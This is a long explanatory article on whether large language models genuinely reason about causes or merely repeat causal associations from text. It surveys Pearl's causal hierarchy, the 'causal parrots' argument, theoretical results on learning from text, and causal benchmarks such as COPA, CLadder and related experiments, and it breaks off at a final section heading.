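# Do Large Language Models Reason About Causes or Repeat Causal Associations? What Qualitative and Quantitative Tests Show

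## Causal commonsense and the two ways of testing it

Causal commonsense is everyday knowledge of what causes what, for example that rain makes roads slippery, overeating leads to weight gain, and a hammer dropped on a foot can break a toe. People use it every day, and courts use it to decide whether a defendant's act caused someone's loss. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many causal commonsense questions correctly, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model may be recalling a causal association, which is a link between a cause and an effect that it picked up from text. Or it may be using causal reasoning, which means deriving the answer from how the causes connect, so that the answer carries over to new wording, new facts and hypothetical changes. Both methods give the same answer to a familiar question, so telling them apart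 takes care.

In *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality*, a survey of more than 200 articles, Cui, Jin and colleagues (2024) use the belief that stepping on a banana peel makes people slip to show how uncertain ordinary causal knowledge is. People who repeat the belief rarely mention whether the peel is fresh or dried, or what the road is like. This missing information is factual uncertainty. There is also causal uncertainty, which means that the effect does not always follow the cause, since some people keep their balance even on a fresh peel.

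The survey takes both terms from Yarlett and Ramscar's *Uncertainty in Causal and Counterfactual Inference* (2002), where the examples of causal uncertainty are clouds that bring no rain and smokers who never get cancer. The survey does not use the terms quite consistently. In the banana case, it classifies a wet or oily road as causal uncertainty because the road may be the true cause of the fall. That is doubt about which of two things caused the effect, whereas Yarlett and Ramscar's examples involve doubt about whether the effect will occur at all. A successor survey by Cui, Mouchel and Faltings (2025), *Uncertainty in Causality*, replaces the two terms with three: aleatoric uncertainty (chance variation), epistemic uncertainty (gaps in knowledge or in the model) and ontological uncertainty (whether the causal link exists). The doubt about the road fits most easily under ontological uncertainty,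 though a single case can involve more than one kind.

Yarlett and Ramscar tested whether people take both factual and causal uncertainty into account. They told students in Edinburgh about Bill, a new acquaintance who carries no lighter but may have tobacco stains under his nails, and asked how likely he was to be a smoker and how likely he was to get cancer one day. Across ten cause-effect pairs, three simple formulas that combined the two uncertainties predicted the students' answers fairly well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.71. In a follow-up with 15 students, formulas that ignored either uncertainty mostly did worse, although in one comparison the loss from ignoring causal uncertainty was marginal. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that people treat causation as a matter of degree, which a test that accepts only yes or no cannot measure.

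### Labels and numbers

In their 2024 survey, Cui and colleagues divide the field's methods by how they handle this uncertainty. Qualitative approaches treat a causal question as classification. In a typical item, a man breaks his toe, and the model must choose whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer that he dropped on his foot. The answer is either right or wrong, so the method, in the survey's terms, bypasses the uncertainty. Quantitative approaches try to measure it by putting a number on causal strength, the degree to which a cause brings about or raises the chance of an effect. Some measures are calculated by comparing the probability of the effect with and without the cause, and others build on how often the words for the two events occur together.

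According to the survey, qualitative methods are intuitive, easy to use, and suited to spotting possible causal links and making simple decisions. It also describes them as imprecise and prone to oversimplifying, for instance by ignoring common causes. Quantitative methods give precise estimates that researchers can compare across quite different pairs of events, but the probabilities are hard to get. People can describe the same event in countless ways, and "no banana peel" covers an endless range of alternative situations, so nobody can list them all. Quantitative methods also need large amounts of good causal data.

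This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of numbers. In the 2025 survey, Cui and colleagues list neglect of common causes as a weakness of probability-based strength measures too, so replacing a label with a number does not remove the problem. They also warn against treating strength as the opposite of uncertainty. A strong link, such as the one from overeating junk food to weight gain, usually has low uncertainty, but high uncertainty means only that the evidence is unclear, and the link could be strong or weak.

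Neither kind of test can show by itself whether a model reasons. A model may pick the hammer because it has memorised the association between hammer and toe, or because it has reasoned about weight and bone. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, caution that multiple-choice items may reward superficial shortcuts. They also report that models with high accuracy on short either-or questions do much worse when they must rate several causes of different strength in a long text. This partly favours quantitative tests, because a graded answer is harder to get right by luck, but a program can also produce a number without reasoning, merely by counting words.

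### From text to causes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that developers train to predict the next word in a text. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across trillions of words. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions.

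Language models learn to predict the next word without labels showing which sentences are causal, so what they learn about causes depends on how people write. Writers signal causes with phrases such as "lead to" but seldom say that two events are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be one reason GPT models have tended to infer causes where there are none. Later training can have the opposite effect. Alibaba's Qwen models often declined to infer a cause even when the text contained enough evidence, perhaps because instruction training had made them cautious. Some causal links, such as the one between drinking water and quenching thirst, are so obvious that people rarely write them down. Zadrozny (2025) also observes in *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* that writers of the training text use "cause" in many senses, from mere association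 to strict law.

Researchers need a description of causes that does not depend on such habits in order to define what a reasoner would have to get right. They usually use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how causes and chance produce each one. A small example, with invented figures, describes people walking down a street. It rains on 20% of days, and 1% of walkers step on a banana peel, whatever the weather. Each walker's steadiness is a random number between 0 and 100. The sign := means "takes its value from", and a yes-or-no variable, such as rain, equals 1 for yes and 0 for no.

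- Wet road := Rain
- Umbrella := Rain, except that chance reverses the value one time in ten
- Fall := 1 if Steadiness is below 1 + 9 × Wet road + 30 × Peel

A walker who encounters no peel falls 1% of the time on a dry road and 10% on a wet one. A peel raises these figures to 31% and 40%.

The street example contains the three basic causal structures. Rain wets the road and the wet road makes people fall, which is a chain. Rain is also a confounder, a common cause of umbrellas and falls, so they tend to occur together although neither causes the other. A fall is a collider, an event with two or more separate causes, here the wet road and the peel. Peels are unrelated to the weather, but the two are linked among walkers who have fallen. For these walkers, the chance that a peel was underfoot is about 24% if the road was dry and about 4% if it was wet, because a wet road is already a likely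 explanation for the fall.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). The street example can illustrate all three.

Seeing means using one observation to infer another. Leaving peels aside, walkers with umbrellas fall about 7.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for walkers without, because 69% of those with umbrellas are out in the rain. Someone who only observed the street might conclude that umbrellas cause falls.

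Doing asks what happens after an intervention, written do(X), which sets a variable from outside. Suppose the city hands every walker an umbrella. That changes nothing about the weather, so the right calculation takes the risk of falling in each kind of weather and weights it by how common that weather is:

P(fall | do(umbrella)) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

If the city confiscated every umbrella instead, the answer would also be 2.8%. The umbrella has no effect, and the sixfold difference in the observations came entirely from the rain.

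Imagining concerns a particular case that has already happened. A woman stepped on a peel on a wet road and fell. Would she have fallen without the peel? Because she fell, her steadiness must have been below 40. Without the peel, she would have fallen only if it was below 10, so the probability is 10/40, or 25%. If an experiment cleared all peels from wet roads, 10% of walkers on those roads would fall. The woman's probability is higher because her fall is evidence that she was less steady than most.

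Pearl stresses that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and observations, but that the reverse does not hold. Observations alone, however many, cannot answer a question about an intervention without assumptions about what causes what. For example, a record of umbrellas and falls would also be consistent with umbrellas causing the falls. In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. Current language models answer such questions fluently, and the debate is now about where those answers come from.

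### What recall and reasoning predict differently

A test can sometimes isolate recall almost completely. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a check in which gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had to list the links in a published causal network given only its name, with no data or description of the variables. For "Asia", a well-known small network about lung disease, the list was almost perfect and left out only one variable, which merges two diagnoses. That list could only have come from memory. For another network, the model listed the correct number of links, 15, but only two were right.

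Most questions are less clear-cut, so experimenters have to look for cases where a model that reasons about causes would answer differently from one that repeats causal associations. Most of the evidence concerns four predictions about where the answers would differ.

If a model reasons about causes, its answers should stay the same when the variables are renamed. Replacing rain, umbrella and fall with X1, X2 and X3 in the street question, while keeping the figures, leaves the correct answer at 2.8%, but a model that relies on a stored link between wet weather and falling can no longer use it. The subtitle of *Caliper* (2026) describes this contrast as "lexical anchors versus causal structure". Building a fair anonymised item, in which placeholders replace the meaningful names, takes care. *DMCD* (2026) presents a system in which a language model drafts a causal diagram from written descriptions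 of the variables. It notes that removing only the descriptions would not separate memory from reasoning, because the variable names also carry strong hints.

A reasoner should follow the stated facts even when they contradict everyday knowledge. An anti-commonsense question might stipulate that a wet street grips better than a dry one, or that smoking prevents cancer. Recall then produces the everyday answer, which is wrong under the stated facts. This is a sharper test than changing the names in a question, because recall leads to a specific wrong answer rather than to no answer. However, a model may also answer wrongly because it treats the strange premise as a mistake and responds to the question the user more likely meant.

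New information should move a reasoner's answer in the right direction. A walker on a wet road with a peel underfoot has a 40% chance of falling, and learning that the road is actually dry should lower that, but only to 31%. Researchers call information that strengthens a causal link a supporter and information that weakens it a defeater. People routinely revise their causal beliefs this way, according to Cui (2025) in *Exploration of Commonsense Causality*. Models have had more difficulty. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that they struggled to judge consistently whether an added factor helps or hinders an effect, and by how much. Those models are now several generations old.

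The same experiments also test the last prediction, that a reasoner's answers should agree with one another. A model that lists factors from weakest to strongest should put them in the same order when it later ranks them. In their 2025 survey, Cui and colleagues report that small models, with seven billion parameters or fewer, barely beat chance at this. Such inconsistency is stronger evidence against reasoning than agreement is for it. Zadrozny found that newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with one another on 88–91% of causal relations between events, compared with a typical 30–70% for human annotators. But models that learned from much the same text could agree because they share the same causal associations.

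Reasoning and recall can also coexist in one model, even within a single answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), models answered yes/no questions whose stated facts contradicted common sense. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations recovered the answer supported by those facts about 97% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only about half the time and tended to follow everyday belief. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, instead attribute causal failures to the lack of a structured representation of causes, which they argue more causal examples in the training text would not have supplied. Each diagnosis may hold for some failures, and a wrong yes or no is consistent with both.

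## Theoretical arguments about what can be learned from text

The causal hierarchy theorem makes precise Pearl's claim that observations alone cannot settle a question about an intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that for every structural causal model, another model produces exactly the same observations but implies a different answer to some question about an intervention. Similarly, even the results of every possible experiment almost always leave some counterfactual questions unanswered, where "almost always" means that a randomly chosen model has zero probability of being an exception.

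In one of their examples, half of the patients take a treatment, half of all patients recover, and recovery is equally common with and without the treatment. One explanation is that the treatment does nothing, in which case giving it to everyone would leave the recovery rate at 1/2. Another is that patients have two hidden traits, each decided by a separate coin toss, and take the treatment only if they have both traits or neither. Patients with the first trait recover with or without treatment, those with only the second would recover if treated but never take the treatment, and those with neither don't recover. This would produce the same records, but giving everyone the treatment would raise the recovery rate to 3/4.

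A randomised trial would reveal that difference, but it would miss others. A treatment might save half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have lived without it. A trial would then find no average effect, just as it would for a sugar pill. If a treated patient dies, we cannot tell from the trial whether that patient would have survived without the treatment.

More data and larger models do not remove the problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) shows that the theorem also applies to neural networks. A network may be flexible enough to express the true causal model and still be unable to find it from observations, because other models fit the observations equally well. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the missing information. In one family of systems, a fixed-length description is enough to answer the observational questions, but the description needed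 to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. These are worst cases, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

Observations can reveal part of the causal structure if we add assumptions. For example, if we assume that patterns in the data are not coincidences, the link between peels and rain that appears only among fallen walkers points to a collider and rules out a chain or a common cause. Researchers who recover causal diagrams from observations rely on such assumptions, and they summarise the rule as "no causes in, no causes out". For language models, the question is whether text already contains causal information.

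### Pearl's change of mind

A table of patient data shows who took a drug and who recovered. A medical article may also report that researchers assigned the drug at random and that it halved the death rate. A language model learns to predict the article's words as it would any other text, but those words report the result of an intervention.

Pearl accepted this point in 2023. Five years earlier, he and Mackenzie had written in *The Book of Why* that machine learning was stuck at the level of association. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl replied that he had needed to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not taken into account that training text can itself contain causal information. He said the restrictions no longer hold when the data are text.

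Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from his book in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT first warned that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it explained that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, an answer Pearl graded A+. He still said that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself". He argued that it has no structure to fit new knowledge into, so a user who asked about inoculations in a problem with the same causal structure would have to start prompting from scratch.

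Pearl's concession corrects a theoretical argument and is hard to dispute. His criticism is a prediction about how well the chatbot's answers generalize, and in the interview he supports it only with his impression of one conversation. That conversation could support either side. ChatGPT might have recalled the solution, since the puzzle came from a well-known book. But its best answer stated that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill. The puzzle has no definite answer without those rules, and their absence may explain some of ChatGPT's early difficulty.

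### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, also start from the fact that text contains causal information, but they use it to argue that language models only recite that information. The causal hierarchy theorem requires causal assumptions from outside the data, and they describe text as a loophole because it can state those assumptions. For example, a scientist can work out from measurements that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can pick up the same fact from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues suggest that only learning from the measurements counts as understanding.

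To make the idea exact, they define a meta structural causal model (meta SCM). One SCM is "meta" with respect to another if observations of the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. The variables of an ordinary SCM are things like rain and falls, while a variable of a meta SCM can be a fact about what causes what.

Their illustration uses a real correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats per person and how many Nobel laureates it has per ten million people. Chocolate presumably does not produce laureates, and national wealth probably explains both. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide everything about a country:

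- Wealth := 1 if coin A lands heads
- Chocolate := 1 if the country is wealthy and coin B lands heads
- Laureates := 1 if the country is wealthy and coin C lands heads

Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates, because all of them are wealthy and only coin C remains to be tossed. If a world government forced every country to eat a lot of chocolate, wealth would stay as it was, and so would the number of laureates:

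P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = P(many laureates) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Observation therefore suggests 1/2, but the correct answer is 1/4. The meta SCM for this example has a single variable, whose value is the causal diagram written as a table of zeros and ones. The table has ones for the links from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, and zeros everywhere else. Anyone who observes that variable learns that chocolate does not affect laureates, and can conclude that the answer is 1/4. A sentence in a language model's training data explaining that rich countries have more chocolate and more laureates would provide the same information.

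However, the number 1/4 is not in the diagram. Zečević and colleagues get it by combining the diagram with the overall share of countries that have many laureates, reasoning that forcing people to eat chocolate leaves that share unchanged. A language model that found the diagram in one document and the share in another, and then answered 1/4, would have made the same inference from recited facts rather than reciting the answer.

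The main claim of "Causal Parrots" is a conjecture called the correlation of causal facts. It states that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact appeared in its training data and was the answer that best reduced its training error. According to the paper, a proof would have to identify the meta SCMs that generated the causal facts in the training data, show that those facts are the answers that minimize training error, and show that models do give them as answers. The paper considers the first two steps arguably infeasible, so its experiments test only the third. A model that reasoned would also give the right facts, so correct answers cannot favour the conjecture over the view that models reason.

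The conclusion that language models "cannot be causal" also fits poorly with the definition in the same paper. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a query if it answers with the right interventional fact, regardless of where the fact came from. By that definition, a model that only repeats what it has read is causal for any question it answers correctly. Zečević and colleagues allow for this by saying that language models are not causal except for answering some subset of causal questions correctly, so the disagreement is about how large that subset is. A model that only repeats what it has read should answer well where people have written the answer down and fail elsewhere, and this can be tested even though the conjecture as a whole cannot.

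*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to choose experiments. The paper accepts that models learn causes from the way scientists write about them, but treats this as a strength because scientists understood the real causes and their wording reflects that. Zečević and colleagues would answer that many writers did not understand the causes, and that a model learns false claims along with true ones. Both points seem right, which suggests that the causal knowledge models recite will be accurate in subjects where the literature is accurate.

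### Passive data about other people's experiments

Even if a model gets all its causal facts from text, it might learn something more general from them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that critics confuse passive data with observational data. Someone who reads about an experiment receives the results passively, but those results still come from an intervention. Web text contains many reports of people trying something, seeing what happened and explaining why, including long accounts of programmers debugging code.

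In one experiment, a neural network was trained purely passively, by imitating records of an expert who worked with small systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every round. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to push a target variable as high as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test rounds, D lay on the strongest causal route to E, and the network could run its own experiments. It discovered the new link, used it, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

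The same researchers gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features, which the model was not told, determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla then had to experiment in a case where the third feature determined the reward. It succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

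The network used a causal link that was absent from all of its training data, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the parrot argument, that a passive learner can only repeat the causal links it has seen. But the systems were tiny, the training records came from an expert who experimented flawlessly, and the learner could intervene during the test, whereas a chatbot asked about smoking and cancer cannot run a trial before it answers. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies.

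### Does predicting the next word stand in the way?

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the training task is the obstacle to causal reasoning. They distinguish two levels of such reasoning, a distinction they take from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Level-1 reasoning is fast, suits simple questions, and retrieves causal knowledge stored in the model's parameters or stated in the prompt. Level-2 reasoning is slower and deduces causal knowledge, including knowledge new to the model. They argue that current language models are capable only of level-1 reasoning.

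One argument is that next-word prediction teaches a model which words follow which, but the order of words in a sentence need not match the order of causes in the world. For example, suppose rain closes a school, so a child stays home and learns a new programming language. A writer could mention the programming first and the rain last. A model that learns from word order may therefore misidentify causes when an unfamiliar text presents events out of causal order. It may also produce a continuation that is common in the training data but contradicts the facts in the prompt.

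The second danger is real, and it is the same tendency to fall back on everyday beliefs that anti-commonsense items are designed to reveal. The point about word order is weaker, because Chi and colleagues concede that a model may have met the same content in many phrasings and can then infer the right causal relations. They claim in a heading that language models cannot perform genuine causal reasoning, but the argument beneath it shows only that such models are, in the words of the subheading, "not necessarily causal". The stronger claim therefore depends on their experiments, in which models did worse on CausalProbe-2024, a set of questions built from news published after the models' training data ended.

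A model that predicts words from left to right can represent any pattern of probabilities over whole texts, whichever event the text mentions first. In the street example without peels, the probability that it rains and a given walker falls is 2%. A model that reads about the rain first can calculate this as 20% (rain) times 10% (a fall, given rain). A model that reads about the fall first can multiply 2.8% (a fall) by about 71% (rain, given a fall) and get the same result. Because both orders give the same probability, a model cannot learn from word order alone which event is the cause. It has to get that from words such as "because", reports of interventions, or other clues.

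A network performs only limited calculation before it produces each word. This limit may prevent it from finishing a long deduction unless it writes down intermediate steps, but does not prevent it from storing the causal links the deduction would use.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites work on a small GPT model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activations contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training distribution. Othello is a favorable case because the list of moves completely determines the position, while a newspaper article leaves out most of the world. Still, the result shows that next-word prediction can yield more than knowledge of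 which word tends to follow which.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models generate text from learned associations and only appear to infer causes from effects, such as rain from a wet lawn. They give the example of a model that completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" because this is the most likely continuation. They consider even a chain of thought to be pattern completion, because a request to think step by step makes the model imitate how people set out their reasoning.

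People also answer that example from memory, so we can infer little from it about harder questions. The most likely continuation of a worked problem is often its correct solution, which a model might find by retrieving a similar problem or by solving the new one. In either case, the model can be described as sampling probable words. Floridi and colleagues remark in passing that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level of description, and the same seems true of whether it counts as association.

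### Learning causes from differences between texts

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same training task. He argues that next-word prediction carries out variational induction, in which one changes the circumstances and sees what difference the change makes. Its central tool is the method of difference. For example, a person in an unfamiliar room flips one switch and leaves the others alone. If a lamp comes on, that switch controls it.

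In a language model, the circumstances are the words so far and the outcome is the next word. Suppose the training text contains a sentence saying that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". Other sentences are the same except that "cat" replaces "dog" and the last word is "Katze", or "French" replaces "German" and the last word is "chien", or "token" replaces "word" and the last word is still "Hund". A model that ignores the change from "German" to "French" will predict some endings wrongly, and so will a model that treats "token" as important. Training reduces such errors, so it pushes the model to distinguish words that affect the ending from words that do not.

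Pietsch extends this to causes. Rain makes streets wet, and when streets are wet, people in raincoats are present 95% of the time. A model that relied even slightly on raincoats would make more errors than one that relied only on rain, so training should teach it to ignore raincoats.

The example depends on the rain being in the text. If a passage mentions raincoats but not the weather, the raincoats are the best available clue, and a well-trained model has to use them. It will then predict wet streets correctly but, as with the umbrellas, get the effect of handing out raincoats wrong. Prediction also does not show which event causes the other. If streets are wet exactly when it rains, wet streets predict rain as well as rain predicts wet streets. A person at a light switch avoids both problems by choosing which switch to flip, but nobody varies the words of the internet one at a time, so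 the causal hierarchy theorem applies to text too.

Pietsch acknowledges several of these difficulties. The method of difference requires that all other relevant circumstances stay the same, a condition he calls homogeneity. If two words always change together, we cannot tell from the text which of them matters. The method also does not separate causal links from definitional ones, such as the link between "dog" and "Hund". He answers that the success of language models justifies the assumptions in hindsight. This is a reasonable reply to doubts about whether the models work, but a less satisfactory one to the question of whether they work by tracking causes.

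His account does explain how a model trained on prediction can continue sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, which it could not do by recitation alone. The account is most convincing for text that describes experiments. If one sentence reports that patients who received the drug recovered and another that patients who received a placebo did not, the word that predicts recovery in the text, "drug", also names its cause.

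### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt start from how well an agent performs, rather than from its training data, and work out what it must have learned. They measure performance by regret, how far an agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. They prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the regret is zero, the model is exact, and for small regret the model's error grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

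An invented bet on the street example illustrates the proof. The bet pays 19 if a walker falls and loses 1 if not, so it is worth taking when the chance of a fall is above 5%. If we ignore peels, and someone wets the road with probability q and otherwise holds the walker upright so that a fall is impossible, the chance of a fall is q × 10%. A perfect agent therefore starts accepting the bet when q passes 50%. An observer who sees only this threshold can divide 5% by 50% to recover the 10% chance of falling on a road that someone has wetted. Richens and Everitt show that an agent's choices on enough bets of this kind reveal the whole causal diagram and its probabilities, for all variables that influence the payoff.

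The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect its payoff by changing the environment. A bet on the weather qualifies, but prescribing a drug does not.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also covers agents that cope without being told.
- Regret must stay low under all mixtures of local interventions, which set or shift a variable without regard to the others. They may affect any variable in the environment, including ones that the agent cannot see.

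A language model that answers causal questions can meet most of these conditions. Its answer does not change the facts in question, the right answer depends on those facts, and the prompt can describe the intervention, for instance that the city now gives every walker an umbrella. The condition on regret is the obstacle, because nobody has shown that a language model answers well under every intervention on everything it can discuss, and known failures, such as those in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, are evidence against it. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a narrower range of interventions still have partial causal knowledge, with the weaker causal links missing. A language model might therefore have a decent causal model of traffic and a poor one of monetary policy.

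The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent stores its knowledge. An agent has learned a causal model, in the theorem's sense, if someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour. An enormous table of memorised decisions would therefore qualify. However, no finite body of text could list the right decision for every possible mixture of interventions, so an agent that met the condition would have had to generalise.

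The result is also consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one, however strong the incentive. If a model trained on text is robust, the causal information must have come from the text, together with any assumptions built into the model's design. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods are sufficient, and cite Zečević and colleagues as one side of that debate.

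Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that reliably achieves many multi-step goals must have learned how its environment moves from one state to the next. Both results still assume that someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces. The 2026 paper drops that assumption and studies agents that see only their own history, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in their memory. These agents are closer to a chatbot that must work out from a conversation which situation the user has in mind, but the paper, like the earlier work, concerns agents that already succeed.

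### People also learn causes from language

If knowledge learned from text did not count as causal knowledge, people would have much less causal knowledge than they think. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never seen the data, let alone run a study. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lists explanation through language as one of the ways people learn causes, along with observation, demonstration and experiment. Pearl likewise says in his interview with Mackenzie that much causal information comes from books, and from teachers who themselves learned it from books.

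According to Pearl, people differ from language models because they are born with a causal template, which they update as new information arrives. He does not say what the template contains, or why training could not produce something similar. Lange and Kording put more weight on people's ability to intervene to check what they have heard, as children constantly do in play. When an experiment would be harmful or difficult, people can combine what they already know. For example, someone who has been burned by a fire and learns that a stove works by getting hot does not need to touch the stove to know that it can burn them.

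Lange and Kording also argue that confounding prevents scale alone from producing causal understanding. Students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades, and no amount of data on time spent and grades will show whether studying less would help. Lange and Kording write that expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions, is needed. Text can contain both, so their objection applies fully only to models that learn from raw measurements. Language models' lack of action is a better contrast, but it has been fading since developers began to connect the models to tools. A model that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message has carried out an intervention and seen its result.

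## Tests that ask for a label

Theoretical arguments don't settle how much causal reasoning a model trained on text does, so researchers have asked models many causal questions. Most of these tests are qualitative, and the model chooses an answer that a program can check against a key.

### Four kinds of question

The question about the man with the broken toe comes from COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a set of 1,000 questions from 2011. Each question gives a premise and two alternatives, and the model must pick the more likely cause or effect. For the premise "I tipped the bottle", the model must choose whether the liquid froze or poured out. The correct alternative comes first or second at random, so guessing scores 50% (Gordon, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*). Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, presented COPA to competing research teams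 as a "deceptively simple" challenge. Since 2019 it has been part of SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests.

*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) provides a much larger set of more than 21,000 causal questions, with written explanations of the causal links. An invented question in this style says that a cook left a metal spoon in boiling soup, and asks whether the handle became hot or the soup became sweet. The explanation would be that metal conducts heat. The models of 2022 had particular difficulty producing valid explanations, a weakness that would not show up in a test that only asks them to choose between two events.

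CRASS consists of multiple-choice questions about counterfactuals. In an invented example, a vase fell on a stone floor and broke, and the question is what would have happened if it had landed on a mattress. The options might be that the vase would have survived, that it would have caught fire, or that the floor would have cracked. Cui and colleagues report that CRASS has 274 questions, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models may be due to chance.

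A model can answer all of these from causal associations, because people have often written about spilled liquids, hot metal and broken vases. CLadder instead aims to give the model the facts it needs to calculate the answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes it as a set of about 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item has four parts: a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query about the graph, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into English. An item based on the street example would state that rain affects both umbrella use and falls, and give the relevant probabilities. It would then ask whether handing out umbrellas would make falls more likely, and the correct answer would be no.

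CLadder's makers also released commonsense and anti-commonsense subsets, and a nonsense subset in which made-up words replace the nouns.

### The causal parrots experiments

Zečević and colleagues argued that language models recite causal facts, and they also ran a set of small experiments. They tested GPT-3, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. None of these models had a separate reasoning phase before answering, but they could write more than a yes or no.

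One test had 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of 2 to 10 variables. Some questions concerned only part of the chain, and others shuffled the statements or the letters. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Luminous 50%, OPT 20% and GPT-4 100%. Luminous failed on chains of 3 to 5 variables but succeeded on chains of 6 to 9. Anyone who can follow the longer chains can follow the shorter ones, so Luminous probably did not reach its correct answers by reasoning.

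A program that always answered yes would have scored 75%, far above the three older models. When Zečević and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, Luminous rose to 75% and OPT to 80%, but in some of these settings the two models gave the same answer to every question. The researchers therefore did not treat the gain as better understanding. The low initial scores are also an unreliable measure of reasoning, since OPT often just repeated the question. Without worked examples, only GPT-4 scored above 75%. With four examples, GPT-3 also answered all 20 questions correctly, but the examples spelled out the reasoning, and Zečević and colleagues point out that a model may simply mirror it.

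A second test asked 36 questions about everyday physics, such as where a ball ends up if someone places it on a tilted board above a bucket. The researchers graded the answers by hand and accepted any plausible one. GPT-4 scored 92%, GPT-3 61%, OPT 19% and Luminous 11%. All three older models answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the researchers added "is what most people say, but in reality" to the prompt, GPT-3 answered that they weigh the same, while Luminous and OPT switched to answering that the feathers are heavier. The added words contain no physics, but they resemble the way writers introduce the answer to a trick question, and GPT-3 may have been responding to that resemblance.

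The third test needed only recall. The researchers took six published causal graphs and asked the models about every pair of variables in both directions, using five wordings such as "Does X cause Y?" and "Are X and Y causally related?". They built a graph from the answers and counted the links that differed from the published one. On a five-variable graph about cancer, GPT-3 averaged 7 errors, GPT-4 7.4, Luminous 10 and OPT 13.2. The published graph has four links, so answering no to every question would have produced only four errors. Zečević and colleagues concluded that the models may be causal parrots, but "rather underwhelming ones". The result fits poorly with their account, which predicts good performance where the facts are in print.

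They were also suspicious of GPT-4's success on the chains and the physics questions, because an earlier version of their paper, with some of the experiments, was public when OpenAI trained GPT-4. They had sent their questions to OpenAI's models under terms that let the company use the questions. They could not prove that the questions had entered the training data, and nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out.

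### CLadder scores and what may explain them

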